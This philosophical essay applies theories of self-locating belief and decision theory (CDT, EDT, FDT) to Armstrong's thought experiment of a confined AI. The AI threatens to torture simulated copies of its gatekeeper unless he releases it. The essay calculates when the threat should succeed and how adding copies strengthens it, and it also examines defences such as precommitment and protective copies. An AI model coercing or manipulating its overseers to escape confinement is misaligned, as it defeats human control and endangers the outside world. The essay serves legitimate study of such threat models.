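3. His credence in heads, on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, should be 10%.

Equal credence follows from the three claims by arithmetic. By the second claim, "heads and I am Al" has a tenth of the combined credence of itself and "tails and I am Al". By the third, it has a tenth of the combined credence of itself and "tails and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities therefore deserve the same credence. By the first claim they share 0.9, so each gets 0.45. The second claim then gives "heads and I am Al" 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and I am the duplicate".

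| | I am Al | I am the duplicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Tails | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The third claim is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with another case, Coma. The researchers again toss the coin and duplicate Al, but this time they put one of the two into a coma. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes, and if it lands tails, the duplicate wakes. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that his credence in heads should still be 10%, because Al knew the chance when he went to sleep and has since learned nothing about how the coin landed.

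Elga argues that Al shouldn't conclude from his memories of being Al that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. If he reasoned this way, whoever woke would announce with relief that he had survived. Al could predict this announcement the night before, even though there was a 90% chance that the duplicate would be the one making it. Elga also rejects a compromise on which Al's memories should raise his credence in heads slightly above 10%.

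The same reasoning works for any two situations in the same world that feel alike. Applying it to each pair means the gatekeeper should assign equal probability to being the original and to being each of the N copies.

### Whether the Coma case begs the question

Feraz Azhar, Alan Guth and Mohammad Hossein Namjoo argue that Elga's defence of the third claim is circular. In their view, Al does learn something relevant to the coin when he wakes in Coma. He is no longer sure that he is Al, and he knows that his identity is now correlated with the result of the toss.

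Suppose that in Toss and Duplication Al would wake with a credence of 0.9 that he is Al. He would then give 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to "heads and I am Al", and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to "tails and I am the duplicate". In Coma only these two possibilities remain, and they are equally likely, so his credence in heads should be 50%. It stays at 10% only if he began with a credence of 0.5 that he is Al, the value Elga set out to prove he should have.

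Elga told them by email that one could avoid the circle by accepting the third claim without a defence, as long as it seems right for reasons that don't depend on the indifference principle. They agreed, but said the claim doesn't seem right to them for such reasons. They still accept the indifference principle as a reasonable default for someone who has no reason to think he is more likely to be one person than the other.

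The third claim has some support. If the researchers ran Coma a thousand times, Al would wake about 100 times and the duplicate about 900 times. An outside observer keeping a tally could see that someone who gave heads a credence of 50% on every waking was wrong about the odds.

In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam (2024) accepts that the coin should guide Al's credence in Coma, but denies that Elga can carry the figure of 10% over to Toss and Duplication. She points out that only one person wakes in Coma, so asking which one he is amounts to asking how the coin landed. In Toss and Duplication, both people wake however the coin lands, and the result doesn't indicate which of them Al is.

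A variation in one of Elga's footnotes makes this reply harder to defend. Both people wake, and five minutes later the researchers use the coin to decide which of them to put into a coma. Suppose Al is 90% confident during those five minutes that he is Al, and then finds himself still awake. The usual rule for learning from evidence then gives him a credence of 50% in heads. If the right answer is 10%, as the tally suggests, then either he was wrong to be so confident or the usual rule fails. Adlam can accept that the rule fails, because she thinks no particular way of revising such beliefs is compulsory, but many people would rather conclude that Al was too confident.

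So Elga's argument shows that someone who starts out favouring the original can reject equal credence only by betting on the coin in a way that loses over many trials or by revising his beliefs in an unusual way.

*Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz 2025) might offer a more general defence of confidence. Schwarz argues that a rational person's beliefs need not match her current evidence, because sound rules for changing one's mind can conflict with that demand when evidence deteriorates over time. In one of his examples, a person has good evidence on Monday that she isn't a brain in a vat, but a duplicate of her brain is created in a vat before Friday. Dave was sure before the conversation that he was flesh and blood, and he might remain sure if he may keep an earlier confidence after losing the evidence for it. But a copy would remember the same confidence and keep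 it too, so Dave would have to explain why he has inherited the belief properly and the copy hasn't.

### Equal credences without exact numbers

Weatherson accepts that Dr. Evil has no reason to favour either possibility but denies that he should therefore have a credence of 0.5 in each. He relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew in the 1920s and 1930s. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots a probability of 1/37. Nobody has such good reason to give an exact probability to a particular copper price in twenty years. Weatherson thinks that being unsure who you are is more like being unsure about the future price of copper.

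He represents this kind of ignorance with a range of credences instead of a single number. Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dr. Evil might range from 0.2 to 0.8, and so might his credence that he is Dup. This treats the two possibilities alike, as the symmetry of the case demands, without assigning each a probability of exactly one half.

Weatherson uses a horse race to show how such ignorance can affect Al's credence about the coin. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows nothing about the horses, and her credence that he rolled a two is one in six. She then hears that Mack's horse has won, which means that he rolled a two if and only if horse two won. Jane has no definite credence that horse two won, so her credence that Mack rolled a two should become vague as well, even though she has heard nothing that favours any particular number. When Al wakes in Coma,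 he knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so Weatherson thinks his credence in heads should become vague for the same reason.

With three million copies, this view would give Dave very little guidance. To treat all the candidates alike, his range of permissible opinions must stay the same however they are reshuffled. If the range includes an opinion that assigns 0.9 probability to his being the original, it must also include, for each copy, an opinion that assigns 0.9 to his being that copy. His credence that he is a copy would then run from 0.1 to at least 0.9. A defender of Elga can reply that Dave knows much more than someone guessing the price of copper, since he knows exactly how many candidates there are and that nothing he can observe favours any of them. Whether that makes his case like roulette depends on whether his situation has a symmetry like that of a roulette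 wheel, and Adlam thinks it doesn't.

Weatherson also argues that the principle fails when there are infinitely many duplicates. Dr. Evil tells Morgan that he has made infinitely many duplicates of her and written a serial number on each in invisible ink. If she must give every number the same credence, that credence has to be zero, because infinitely many equal credences above zero would add up to more than one. But then her credences add up to zero, even though she is certain that she has a number. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of a list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite.

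Things get worse when Dr. Evil makes all the duplicates immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years, and records the number of wipes on their right legs. If the number on Morgan's left leg is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many numbers that could be on her right leg are 57 or lower, so she should be certain that the number on her right leg is larger. The same holds for any number on her left leg. But if she starts from the number on her right leg, the same reasoning makes her certain that the number on her left leg is at least as large.

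This may concern Dave even though Armstrong's AI runs on a finite machine, because Weatherson gives a case in which infinity is only a remote possibility. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases him for the time being, makes two duplicates, tells them the same story and rolls again. He keeps doubling the size of the group until a six comes up, then tortures the latest group. If no six ever comes up, he tortures everyone. Going by the die, Odysseus has one chance in six of being tortured. But if the process ends with one Odysseus, Dr. Evil tortures him, if it ends with three he tortures two, and if it ends with seven he tortures four. He tortures more than half of them however the die falls, so if Odysseus goes by the number of duplicates, he should think he is more likely than not to be tortured.

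This conflict disappears if Dr. Evil can run only a fixed number of rounds and lets everybody go when he runs out. In one outcome he then tortures nobody, so it is no longer true that, whatever happens, most of the people he makes will suffer. A confined AI is limited in the same way. The defender of equal credence can also reject countable additivity, as the mathematician Bruno de Finetti did because it rules out spreading belief evenly over infinitely many numbers. Weatherson's cases give a reason to distrust the indifference principle in general, but little reason to distrust it when Dave knows that there are exactly three million copies.

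### Whether there is a correct answer

Adlam's objection applies even to a single duplicate. She contrasts Dr. Evil with someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is. Biological processes caused that person to wake when she did, so evidence about sleep can guide her credence. She also wakes only once that morning, so each time she considers belongs to a different possible world. Dr. Evil is unsure of his position within a single world that contains both Dr. Evil and Dup, and no physical process determined which of them he would be. Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty, and argues that in such cases rationality requires only that a person's credences be consistent with one another.

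*Realism about the external world* (2026) raises a similar doubt. It asks what you should expect if somebody scans you in your sleep and runs many slightly different copies of you on a computer. Physics describes one person now and many later, but it doesn't give a probability that you will wake as any one of them.

In *Questioning Self-Location* (2026), Adlam argues that the bets equal credence leads to do not show that rationality requires it. She imagines seven duplicates who wake with hair of seven different colours and must each bet on their own colour before seeing a mirror. If they want to maximise their combined winnings, each should treat the colours as equally likely. But if the red-haired duplicate will die shortly after the experiment and never enjoy her winnings, the duplicates might reasonably prefer a strategy that benefits only the other six. They would then bet as if none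 of them could have red hair. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, these credences only record how much a person cares about each of the people she might be, and that rationality does not tell anyone whom to care about.

The same problem arises if the aim is to believe the truth. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) proposes that anyone who gives a rule for credences should name a goal and show how the rule helps achieve it. Here the choice of goal determines the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. If the goal is for as many people as possible at the simulated and real terminals to be right about who they are, each should believe he is a copy, since three million will be right and only one wrong. If the goal is for the one person who can release the AI to be right, each should believe he is the original.

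Adlam also doubts that people are the right things to count when applying the principle. Someone who divided the results of a die roll into "one" and "not one", and gave them equal credence, would expect a one half the time. Experience with dice shows that it is better to count the six faces, because the way people throw dice doesn't favour any of them. No experiment could similarly show that Dave should count people rather than, say, kilograms of hardware.

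On Adlam's view, the gatekeeper's credence that he is a copy only reflects how much he cares about the copies, so the threat to him is just the threat to the copies in another form. He may think of himself as the original and disregard the danger, or he may equally well think of himself as a copy. Adlam likewise says that high and low credence are both permissible in response to the general argument that we live in a simulation.

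The example of the two strangers with amnesia in the previous section makes this hard to accept. Each is afraid of being the patient in Room 2, and the fear seems to be about where he is, not how much he cares for the man next door. The philosopher David Builes, whom Adlam discusses, gives another reason for equal credence. If Dave is confident that he is the original, then every copy, with the same evidence and habits of thought, is equally confident and wrong. Adlam replies that their disagreement shows a mistake only if there was a correct credence. Her reply is consistent, but a frightened man who accepted it would have to believe that nothing about his evidence makes it more or less reasonable to expect pain.

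Elga still treats some of these matters as unsettled. In *Decision Theory*, his description of a Princeton seminar, Elga (2025) asks whether there is a distinctive kind of uncertainty about who one is and, if so, how to represent it. For a gatekeeper who knows that N copies exist, N/(N + 1) is still the most natural credence in being one of them, but it is a sensible default that no one has proved correct.

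### When the copies may not exist

A real gatekeeper would have only the AI's word that the copies exist. He can use the indifference principle to divide his credence within a world that contains copies, but not to judge how likely that world is compared with one that contains only him. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), discussing Elga's work on a related puzzle, stresses that even when three situations feel the same, the principle gives them equal credence only if they belong to the same world.

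*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes two rules. According to the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as though someone had picked her at random from a larger population of observers, because before looking at her own memories she could not have said which of them she was. According to the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses that make her existence more likely. In practice, she multiplies her credence in each world by the number of people in it whose situation feels exactly like hers.

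Suppose that, before considering which person he might be, Dave has a credence p of 0.001 that a million conscious copies of him exist, and 0.999 that none do. Suppose he also applies the self-sampling assumption, counting only people in exactly his state. All of those people are reading the AI's question whether or not copies exist, so the fact that he is reading it is not evidence either way. His credence that copies exist stays at 0.001. He multiplies this by 1,000,000/1,000,001, the probability that he is a copy if copies exist, and gets a credence of about 0.1% that he is one.

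If he uses the self-indication assumption instead, he multiplies the probability of each world by the number of people in his state in that world. This gives 0.001 × 1,000,001, or about 1,000, for the world with copies, and 0.999 × 1, or about 1, for the world without them. The world with copies is now about a thousand times as likely as the other, and his credence that he is a copy is about 99.9%. If there is a probability p that N copies exist, this credence is pN/(pN + 1), which is more than one half when pN is more than 1.

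A gatekeeper who prefers the lower figure has to justify his choice of population, because the self-sampling assumption does not specify one. Here is how his credence changes, with p and N as before:

| Assumption | Population from which Dave imagines being picked | Credence that he is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Only people in exactly his state | About 0.1% |
| Self-sampling | Dave, any copies and 999 other people | About 50% |
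| Self-sampling | Dave, any copies and eight billion other people | About 99.9% |
| Self-indication | None needed | About 99.9% |

In the second row, if there are no copies, a random pick from the thousand people would land on Dave once in a thousand times. If there are a million copies, it would nearly always land on someone in Dave's state. Dave is therefore about a thousand times more likely to find himself in that state if the copies exist, which cancels his initial doubt. Widening the population strengthens this effect until the result matches that of the self-indication assumption.

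The self-indication assumption avoids this choice but has an awkward consequence, which Bostrom illustrated with the thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies that the universe contains a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because our own existence already makes the theory with more observers about a trillion times as likely. The AI could exploit the same reasoning by claiming to have made more copies. If Dave thought there was only one chance in a billion that it had made a trillion copies, pN would again be 1,000, and he would again be 99.9% sure that he was one of them. He could avoid this only if his credence in the AI's claim fell at least as fast as the claimed number of copies rose.

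The low figure may also depend on there being only one Dave. Suppose a thousand gatekeepers in identical rooms read the same threat, and just one of their AIs has made a million copies. Then 1,001,000 people in the same world are reading the message, and 1,000,000 of them are copies. If their situations feel exactly alike, the indifference principle by itself gives each of them a credence of about 99.9% that he is a copy. If the universe is infinite and nearly every possible state of a human brain occurs somewhere, as Bostrom considered possible, such gatekeepers may really exist. But more gatekeepers would not reduce Dave's doubt about whether computers can support experience, because if they can't, none of the AIs has made a conscious copy.

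Read literally, Armstrong's wording means that the copies exist only if Dave refuses. A gatekeeper who is certain that the original will agree can therefore be certain that he is the original. If he thinks the original has a 0.6 probability of refusing, he should multiply his credence in the AI's claims by 0.6 before applying either assumption.

Philosophers disagree about which assumption to use. The readings for Elga's 2025 seminar include a 2024 paper by Matthew Adelstein whose title calls alternatives to the self-indication assumption "doomed", but the self-sampling assumption remains in use. Until somebody settles the question, a gatekeeper who thinks the AI's claim very improbable can conclude that he is very probably the original only if he also has a reason to reject the self-indication assumption and to keep the population small.

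### Outnumbering the copies

If credence follows the number of copies, a gatekeeper might protect himself by making copies of himself. Elga noticed that Dr. Evil could have done this by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation before the message arrived, each in a state that matched his own and each facing torture if it ever surrendered. With 300 such brains, he would have one chance in 302 of being Dup and 300 chances in 302 of being one of the brains, so he would have more to fear from surrendering than from holding out. The Philosophy Defense Force could reply by creating thousands of brains that suffer if they don't surrender, and Dr. Evil could then create millions. Elga took the name "brain race" for this contest from Stephanie Lewis, and admitted he was uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on it.

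Elga argues that Dr. Evil can trust his memory enough to believe that Dr. Evil installed the brains, without believing that he himself is Dr. Evil. Elga is replying to the objection that Dr. Evil's defence defeats itself, because he believes the brains exist only on the strength of remembering that he installed them, and if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he is the man who installed them.

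A reader of Armstrong's post proposed a kinder version. The gatekeeper commits in advance that if he ever builds a superintelligent AI, he will have it use a significant part of a galaxy's resources to simulate people in exactly his current situation. Any simulated person who refuses to release the AI will get a surprise party, followed by a blissful life. The confined AI has only the hardware in its box, so the gatekeeper should think he is much more likely to be in one of the happy simulations than in one of the AI's. The reader added that this would not reassure someone who thinks preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness.

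If the AI and the gatekeeper were both certain to carry out their plans, three million hostile copies and three billion protective ones would leave the gatekeeper with a credence of about 0.1% that he is a hostile copy. But he has to allow for doubt about his own plan as well as the AI's, and the effect of that doubt depends on which assumption he uses. Let q be his credence that he will create the protective copies. If he uses the self-sampling assumption with the narrow population and q is 0.1, the promise removes at most a tenth of his credence that he is a hostile copy, however many protective copies he plans, because in the other nine-tenths of cases they never exist. If he uses the self-indication assumption, a large enough promise can make up for any doubt. With p at 0.001 and N at one million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a billion protective copies would lower his credence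 that he is a hostile copy from 99.9% to about 0.1%.

But the AI can make promises on the same scale. It could say that if it ever escapes by some other route, it will use a galaxy of its own to torture copies of every gatekeeper who refused. Each side can always name a larger number than the other, so the gatekeeper is protected only while he has reason to expect that he will have more computing power than the AI. That expectation may be reasonable if the AI stays in its box, but it is much less clearly so if the AI might get out.

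The brain race shows that a gatekeeper who follows the indifference principle gives anyone with enough computers some control over what he believes about himself. It doesn't show that the principle is false. Someone who prints more losing lottery tickets reduces your chance of holding the winning one, even if he does it to manipulate you. Those who accept Weatherson's or Adlam's view are less exposed to this problem, since neither thinks that adding copies must raise a person's credence in any definite way.

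The protective plan also has a moral drawback, because it would deceive and frighten billions of simulated people before they learned that they were safe, just as the AI deceives and frightens the copies it simulates.

The original gatekeeper would also be unable to create the protective copies until long after he had refused and the danger had passed. Keeping his promise to create them would then use part of a galaxy and could no longer do him any good. If he can foresee at the terminal that he won't keep the promise, it doesn't protect him there.

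## What each decision theory advises once the threat is believed

Suppose Dave is certain that the AI's claims are true, so p is 1. The N copies already exist, as in Alexander's version. They can feel pain, and the AI will torture those that refuse and spare those that agree. Dave follows the indifference principle, so his credence that he is a copy is N/(N + 1). Philosophers disagree about how someone in his position should choose. Some think he should consider only what his act would cause. Others think he should also consider the evidence his act would give him about things he can't affect, such as the answer another Dave is giving at another terminal.

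### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, the puzzle from the first section about a predictor and two boxes. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box. The predictor has been right 99% of the time.

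Under causal decision theory (CDT), a person should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. In Newcomb's problem, nothing the chooser does now can change what is in the closed box. If his credence that the box is full is 0.3, he expects $300,000 from taking it alone and $301,000 from taking both. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever his credence. A friend who could see into the closed box and wanted him to be as rich as possible would tell him to take both, whether it was full or empty.

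Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a person should choose the act he would most like to learn he had chosen. If he learned that he had taken only the closed box, he would be 99% sure that it was full and would expect $990,000. If he learned that he had taken both boxes, he would expect only $11,000, so he should take only the closed box. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) write in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that EDT and CDT both recommend the act with the best distribution of outcomes, but CDT holds fixed everything outside the chooser's control. They think it is far from clear that EDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem is irrational.

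People who follow EDT usually leave with a million dollars and people who follow CDT with a thousand. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people. They also point to a case in which EDT does worse. In this case, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion in the arteries causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Someone who enjoys smoking loses nothing by smoking, yet EDT in its standard form recommends that she abstain, because learning that she had smoked would be evidence that she has the lesion.

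Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) to get the better result in both cases. Under FDT, a person should choose as if fixing the output of his decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the predictor's model of him to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which must give the same answer to the same sum. The chooser can't coherently imagine taking both boxes while an accurate model of him takes one, so he takes one box. The smoker can smoke because a lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning.

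*On Functional Decision Theory* shows how unusual this is with a version in which both boxes are transparent. Someone who can see the million and the thousand would get all of it by taking both boxes. But under FDT, she has to ask what would have happened if taking both were the right choice, and in that case the predictor would have left one box empty. She therefore takes only the million and leaves behind the $1,000 she can see.

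### When the predictor simulates the chooser

In all these versions, the chooser knows who he is. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the chooser's thoughts in detail, because a stray memory or a broken pencil could change his mind. If the simulation is conscious, the chooser can't tell whether he is real or simulated.

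Suppose he gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. If he is real, he gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. If he is simulated, he can make the predictor put $1 million in the real box by taking one. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 minus 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. CDT now agrees with EDT, but without treating his choice as evidence. It advises taking one box because he may be the simulated chooser, whose decision causes the predictor to fill the real box. The friend who could see everything would now tell the real chooser to take both boxes and the simulated one to take one.

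This argument assumes that a simulated chooser cares how much money the real one gets. If he cares only about himself, his choice as a simulation makes no difference to him, so he should choose as though he were real, and under CDT he should take both boxes. The paper doubts that such indifference is coherent, because who a person is changes from minute to minute, and someone with no concern for people who closely resemble him would have no reason to care about his own future. The threat from Armstrong's AI doesn't depend on concern for others, because a simulated gatekeeper who refuses will suffer himself.

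*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses a related case with two AI agents. Each agent does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Before choosing, they watch a simulation of themselves playing the same game. If the simulated agents don't watch a simulation of their own, the real agents can tell that they are real, and they betray each other. But if the simulations are nested, an agent can't tell whether it is real. It has to weigh what it would gain from betrayal if it is real against how its choice would influence the real agents if it isn't, which can make cooperation stable. Kovarik and colleagues note that the same arrangement can be used for extortion.

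The agents in that model care only about what happens in the real world, whereas a copy of Dave has a thousand years of his own pain at stake. But both cases depend on the chooser being unable to tell whether he is simulated. If the original Dave noticed anything a copy could not have seen, he could refuse without fear for himself.

### The threshold for release

The table shows how much harm a person's own answer causes in each case:

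| Who is answering | Credence | Releases the AI | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | N/(N + 1) | 0 | T |
| The original | 1/(N + 1) | L | 0 |

Neither answer is better in every row, so Dave can't settle the matter as the follower of CDT does in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. He has to weigh each row by his credence. The expected harm from refusing is N/(N + 1) × T, and the expected harm from releasing is 1/(N + 1) × L. Under CDT, he should release the AI if

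N/(N + 1) × T > 1/(N + 1) × L.

Multiplying both sides by N + 1 gives a simpler condition: he should release the AI if N × T is greater than L.

Here is the result for a million copies, with T set at one unit, for two illustrative values of L:

| | L = 100,000 | L = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from refusing | About 1 | About 1 |
| Expected harm from releasing | About 0.1 | About 100 |
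| CDT recommends | Release | Refuse |

In the right-hand column, Dave is 99.9999% sure he is a copy and his answer will have no effect outside the simulation. He should refuse anyway, because one chance in a million of causing 100 million units of harm is worse than the near-certainty of one unit. So a gatekeeper can accept everything the AI tells him, including the odds, and still have a good reason to keep it confined. The two recommendations switch when L is one million, where releasing the AI would be exactly as bad as torturing a million people.

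This threshold rises with the number of copies. Doubling the number hardly changes Dave's credence that he is a copy, but it halves his credence that he is the original, and so halves the expected harm from releasing the AI. L would then have to be twice as large to justify refusing. The AI can therefore keep weakening Dave's reason to refuse by adding more copies.

### Counting everyone's suffering

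So far, Dave has considered only the effects of his own answer. Suppose instead that he cares about every copy and, because they think as he does, treats all their choices as one. If they all release the AI, the harm is L. If they all refuse, the AI tortures N people and the harm is N × T. He should release the AI if N × T is greater than L, which is the same threshold as before.

The two calculations agree because the first one gives each person's share of the second. When L is 100,000, everyone refusing does 900,000 units more harm than everyone releasing the AI, or about 0.9 units for each of the 1,000,001 people. This is the same as the gap between 1 and 0.1 in the table. The simulated version of Newcomb's problem has the same pattern. With a nearly perfect predictor, the advantage of taking one box is almost $999,000 under EDT, twice the CDT figure, because EDT counts the choices of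 both the real person and the simulated one.

The agreement holds even if the copies are imperfect. If their answers match less reliably, Dave's refusal is weaker evidence that the other copies will refuse and suffer, but also weaker evidence that the original will keep the AI confined. Both effects shrink in the same proportion, so the threshold doesn't change.

FDT leads to the same threshold for a gatekeeper who cares about everyone, as long as the AI would make its threat even if it predicted a refusal. Normally, a follower of FDT would also ask whether predicting a refusal would have stopped the AI from making the threat.

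Dave can't do better against Armstrong's AI by tossing a coin, even though the ideal outcome would be for the original to refuse and all the copies to release. If everyone refuses with a probability of one half, the expected harm is half of N × T plus half of L, which always lies between the harm from refusing and the harm from releasing. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and finds that randomising helps choosers very slightly. They should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which gains them an average of eight cents. Armstrong's AI doesn't go by the majority, so a copy whose coin tells him to refuse is tortured whatever the others do.

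### Caring about oneself and the world

CDT and EDT can disagree if Dave's sympathies are narrower. Suppose that, whether or not he is a copy, he cares about his own pain and about the people in the outside world, but not about the other copies. He remembers having a family out there and doesn't want the AI to reach them.

Under CDT, nothing changes, because his answer never affected the other copies. If L is 100,000, he should still release the AI, because he is almost certainly a copy and his release would almost certainly do his family no harm. Under EDT, he should refuse if all the answers match. Learning that he had released the AI would then mean that the original had released it too, and that the harm of 100,000 units was certain. Learning that he had refused would mean about one unit of harm, his own torture.

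This is close to another case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, in which a woman and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and must each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1 million, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under CDT, each should defect, because defecting gains her an extra $1,000 whatever the other does, so they each end up with $1,000. Under EDT and FDT, both should cooperate.

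If every Dave follows CDT, they all release the AI, and each gets a result he considers 100,000 times worse than if they had all refused. A defender of CDT can reply that no copy could have prevented this by refusing, and that a copy who refused would only have added his own torture to the disaster. That is true of each copy, but anyone who finds it absurd for the twins to defect is likely to find this outcome absurd too.

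EDT recommends that a gatekeeper with these sympathies refuse, even if the answers are only weakly linked. Suppose another person's answer has a 51% chance of matching his. Releasing the AI then raises his credence that the original releases it from about 49% to about 51%. Two per cent of 100,000 is 2,000 units, far more than the one unit he expects to suffer if he refuses.

Another reader of Armstrong's post imagined an AI that knows too little about its gatekeeper to copy him, so it simulates randomly chosen people instead. A simulated person's answer would then be almost no evidence of what the real gatekeeper will do, but it would still determine whether the AI tortures that simulated person. If someone facing the threat thought he was probably one of these simulated people, EDT would give him the same advice as CDT.

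The table below compares the conditions for release when everyone's answers match. In the top row, L is only the original's own loss if the AI goes free, since a completely selfish copy would not mind the AI's escape.

| What the gatekeeper cares about | CDT recommends release if | EDT recommends release if |
|---|---|---|
| Only himself | N × T > L | N × T > L |
| His own pain and the outside world | N × T > L | N/(N + 1) × T > L |
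| Everyone, including all the copies | N × T > L | N × T > L |

In the middle row, EDT recommends release only if the AI's escape would be less bad than one person's torture, no matter how many copies there are.

### A change of mind when the message arrives

Suppose Dave learns at breakfast that the AI will make its threat at ten o'clock whatever he does. He can make a commitment, which is an arrangement that binds him to a stated course of action even when he no longer gains by it. For instance, he might ask a colleague to ensure that he can only refuse. The copies will inherit this arrangement along with everything else about him, so they will have to refuse too.

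At breakfast, Dave still knows that he is the original, assuming the AI starts its copies later in the morning. Armstrong's AI starts them five minutes before it speaks. At any moment the copies also experience, Dave would already have to wonder whether he was one of them.

If Dave is selfish and thinks of the copies as other people, he should bind himself. The AI can't torture the original, so he will lose nothing by refusing. If he doesn't bind himself, he can foresee that he will release the AI at ten and lose L, so he should be willing to accept almost any loss up to L to bind himself.

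At ten o'clock, with a million copies and L at 100,000, he expects about one unit of harm from refusing and 0.1 from releasing, so he now wants to get out of the arrangement. If his colleague sells him a way out, the original will have paid twice, first to keep the AI confined and then to let it go.

By ten o'clock, Dave no longer knows which person he is, so he doesn't know whose interests count as his own. He has learned nothing new about the AI since breakfast, because he already knew what it would say and do.

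A follower of CDT who faces Newcomb's problem also changes her mind, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would happily bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. Once the prediction is made, she can't influence it, so she wants both boxes. A comment on *can you control the past* adds that, oddly, if followers of CDT agree to reform, they will take one box only when the predictor bases its prediction on them after the reform. They will still take both if it made the prediction earlier, even if it foresaw the reform.

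Switching to EDT would not necessarily stop Dave from changing his mind, because the change isn't caused by losing influence over a prediction. A completely selfish follower of EDT would also bind himself at breakfast and regret it at ten. But a gatekeeper who counts every copy's pain wouldn't change his mind under either theory, because he compares N × T with L both times. Nor would a selfish man who accepted Parfit's view and cared about his copies as continuations of himself, because at breakfast he would already count their torture as his own loss.

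Yudkowsky and Soares claim that followers of FDT don't need to bind themselves, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot. This is hard to apply to a selfish Dave, because the best disposition for the original is to refuse, and the best for each copy is to release. According to *notes on can you control the past*, a decision procedure controls the future of each of its instances. But Dave's procedure has 1,000,001 instances with different futures, and FDT doesn't specify which of those futures he should care about. If only the original's future matters, they should all refuse, and a million copies will be tortured for the original's sake. If everyone's future matters equally, they should all release the AI whenever N × T is greater than L.

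### Copies that suffer whatever they answer

One reader of Armstrong's post proposed a harsher version of the threat. If the gatekeeper refuses to release the AI, it will create several million simulated people, put each of them through a conversation like this one, and torture them all whatever they answer. If he agrees, it will create nobody.

Under CDT, a selfish gatekeeper should refuse. If he is a copy, the AI will torture him whatever he chooses. If he is the original, the AI can't torture him, and releasing it would only bring the harm L on himself. A gatekeeper who follows CDT but cares about the copies should release the AI if N × T is greater than L, as in the plain threat to the copies, because the original's refusal would cause the AI to create and torture them.

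EDT gives the selfish gatekeeper different advice. If he refuses, he can infer that the original refused, since he is either the original or a copy who exists only because the original refused. There are then N + 1 people in his situation, and he is almost certainly one of the N copies the AI will torture. If he releases the AI, the original has released it too, assuming everyone's answers match. There are then no copies, so he must be the original and is safe. He should release the AI as long as its escape would harm him by less than N/(N + 1) × T. If T is one unit and the escape would harm him by half a unit, EDT recommends release and CDT recommends refusal.

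CDT and EDT give different advice here because the gatekeeper's answer no longer causes his torture. In Armstrong's version, a copy can save himself by agreeing, so both theories take the danger into account. Here, a copy will be tortured whatever he says. Refusing is evidence that he is a copy, just as smoking is evidence of a problem in the smoker's arteries, but CDT tells him to ignore that evidence because refusing doesn't make him a copy.

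FDT seems to give the same advice as EDT if the copies run Dave's decision procedure. A copy could reason that if this procedure led to release, the AI would never have created him. If the AI simulated people who reason differently, the original Dave's answer would not depend on their procedure, and FDT would give the same advice as CDT.

The reader thought that the simulated people need not resemble the gatekeeper at all, and might even belong to another species. That claims too much, because the indifference principle applies only to situations that feel exactly alike. Suppose, to give the argument a better chance, that the simulated people feel just as Dave does, but that chance events make their answers independent of the original's. Suppose also that everyone is equally likely to release or refuse, and that N is a million. Dave's chance of escaping torture then depends on which of the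 two assumptions from the previous section he accepts:

| | If he releases | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, counting only people in exactly his state | About two in three | About two in a million |
| Self-indication | About two in a million | About two in a million |

The argument for release still works under the self-sampling assumption, even though the answers are independent. It fails under the self-indication assumption, because the worlds in which the original refused contain so many people that Dave is almost certainly a copy whatever he says. Making the copies more alike helps less than one might expect. If each copy had a 99% chance of giving the same answer as the original, about 10,000 copies would still agree to release the AI in a world where the original refused. Under the self-indication assumption, someone who released it would then have only about one chance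 in 10,000 of being safe.

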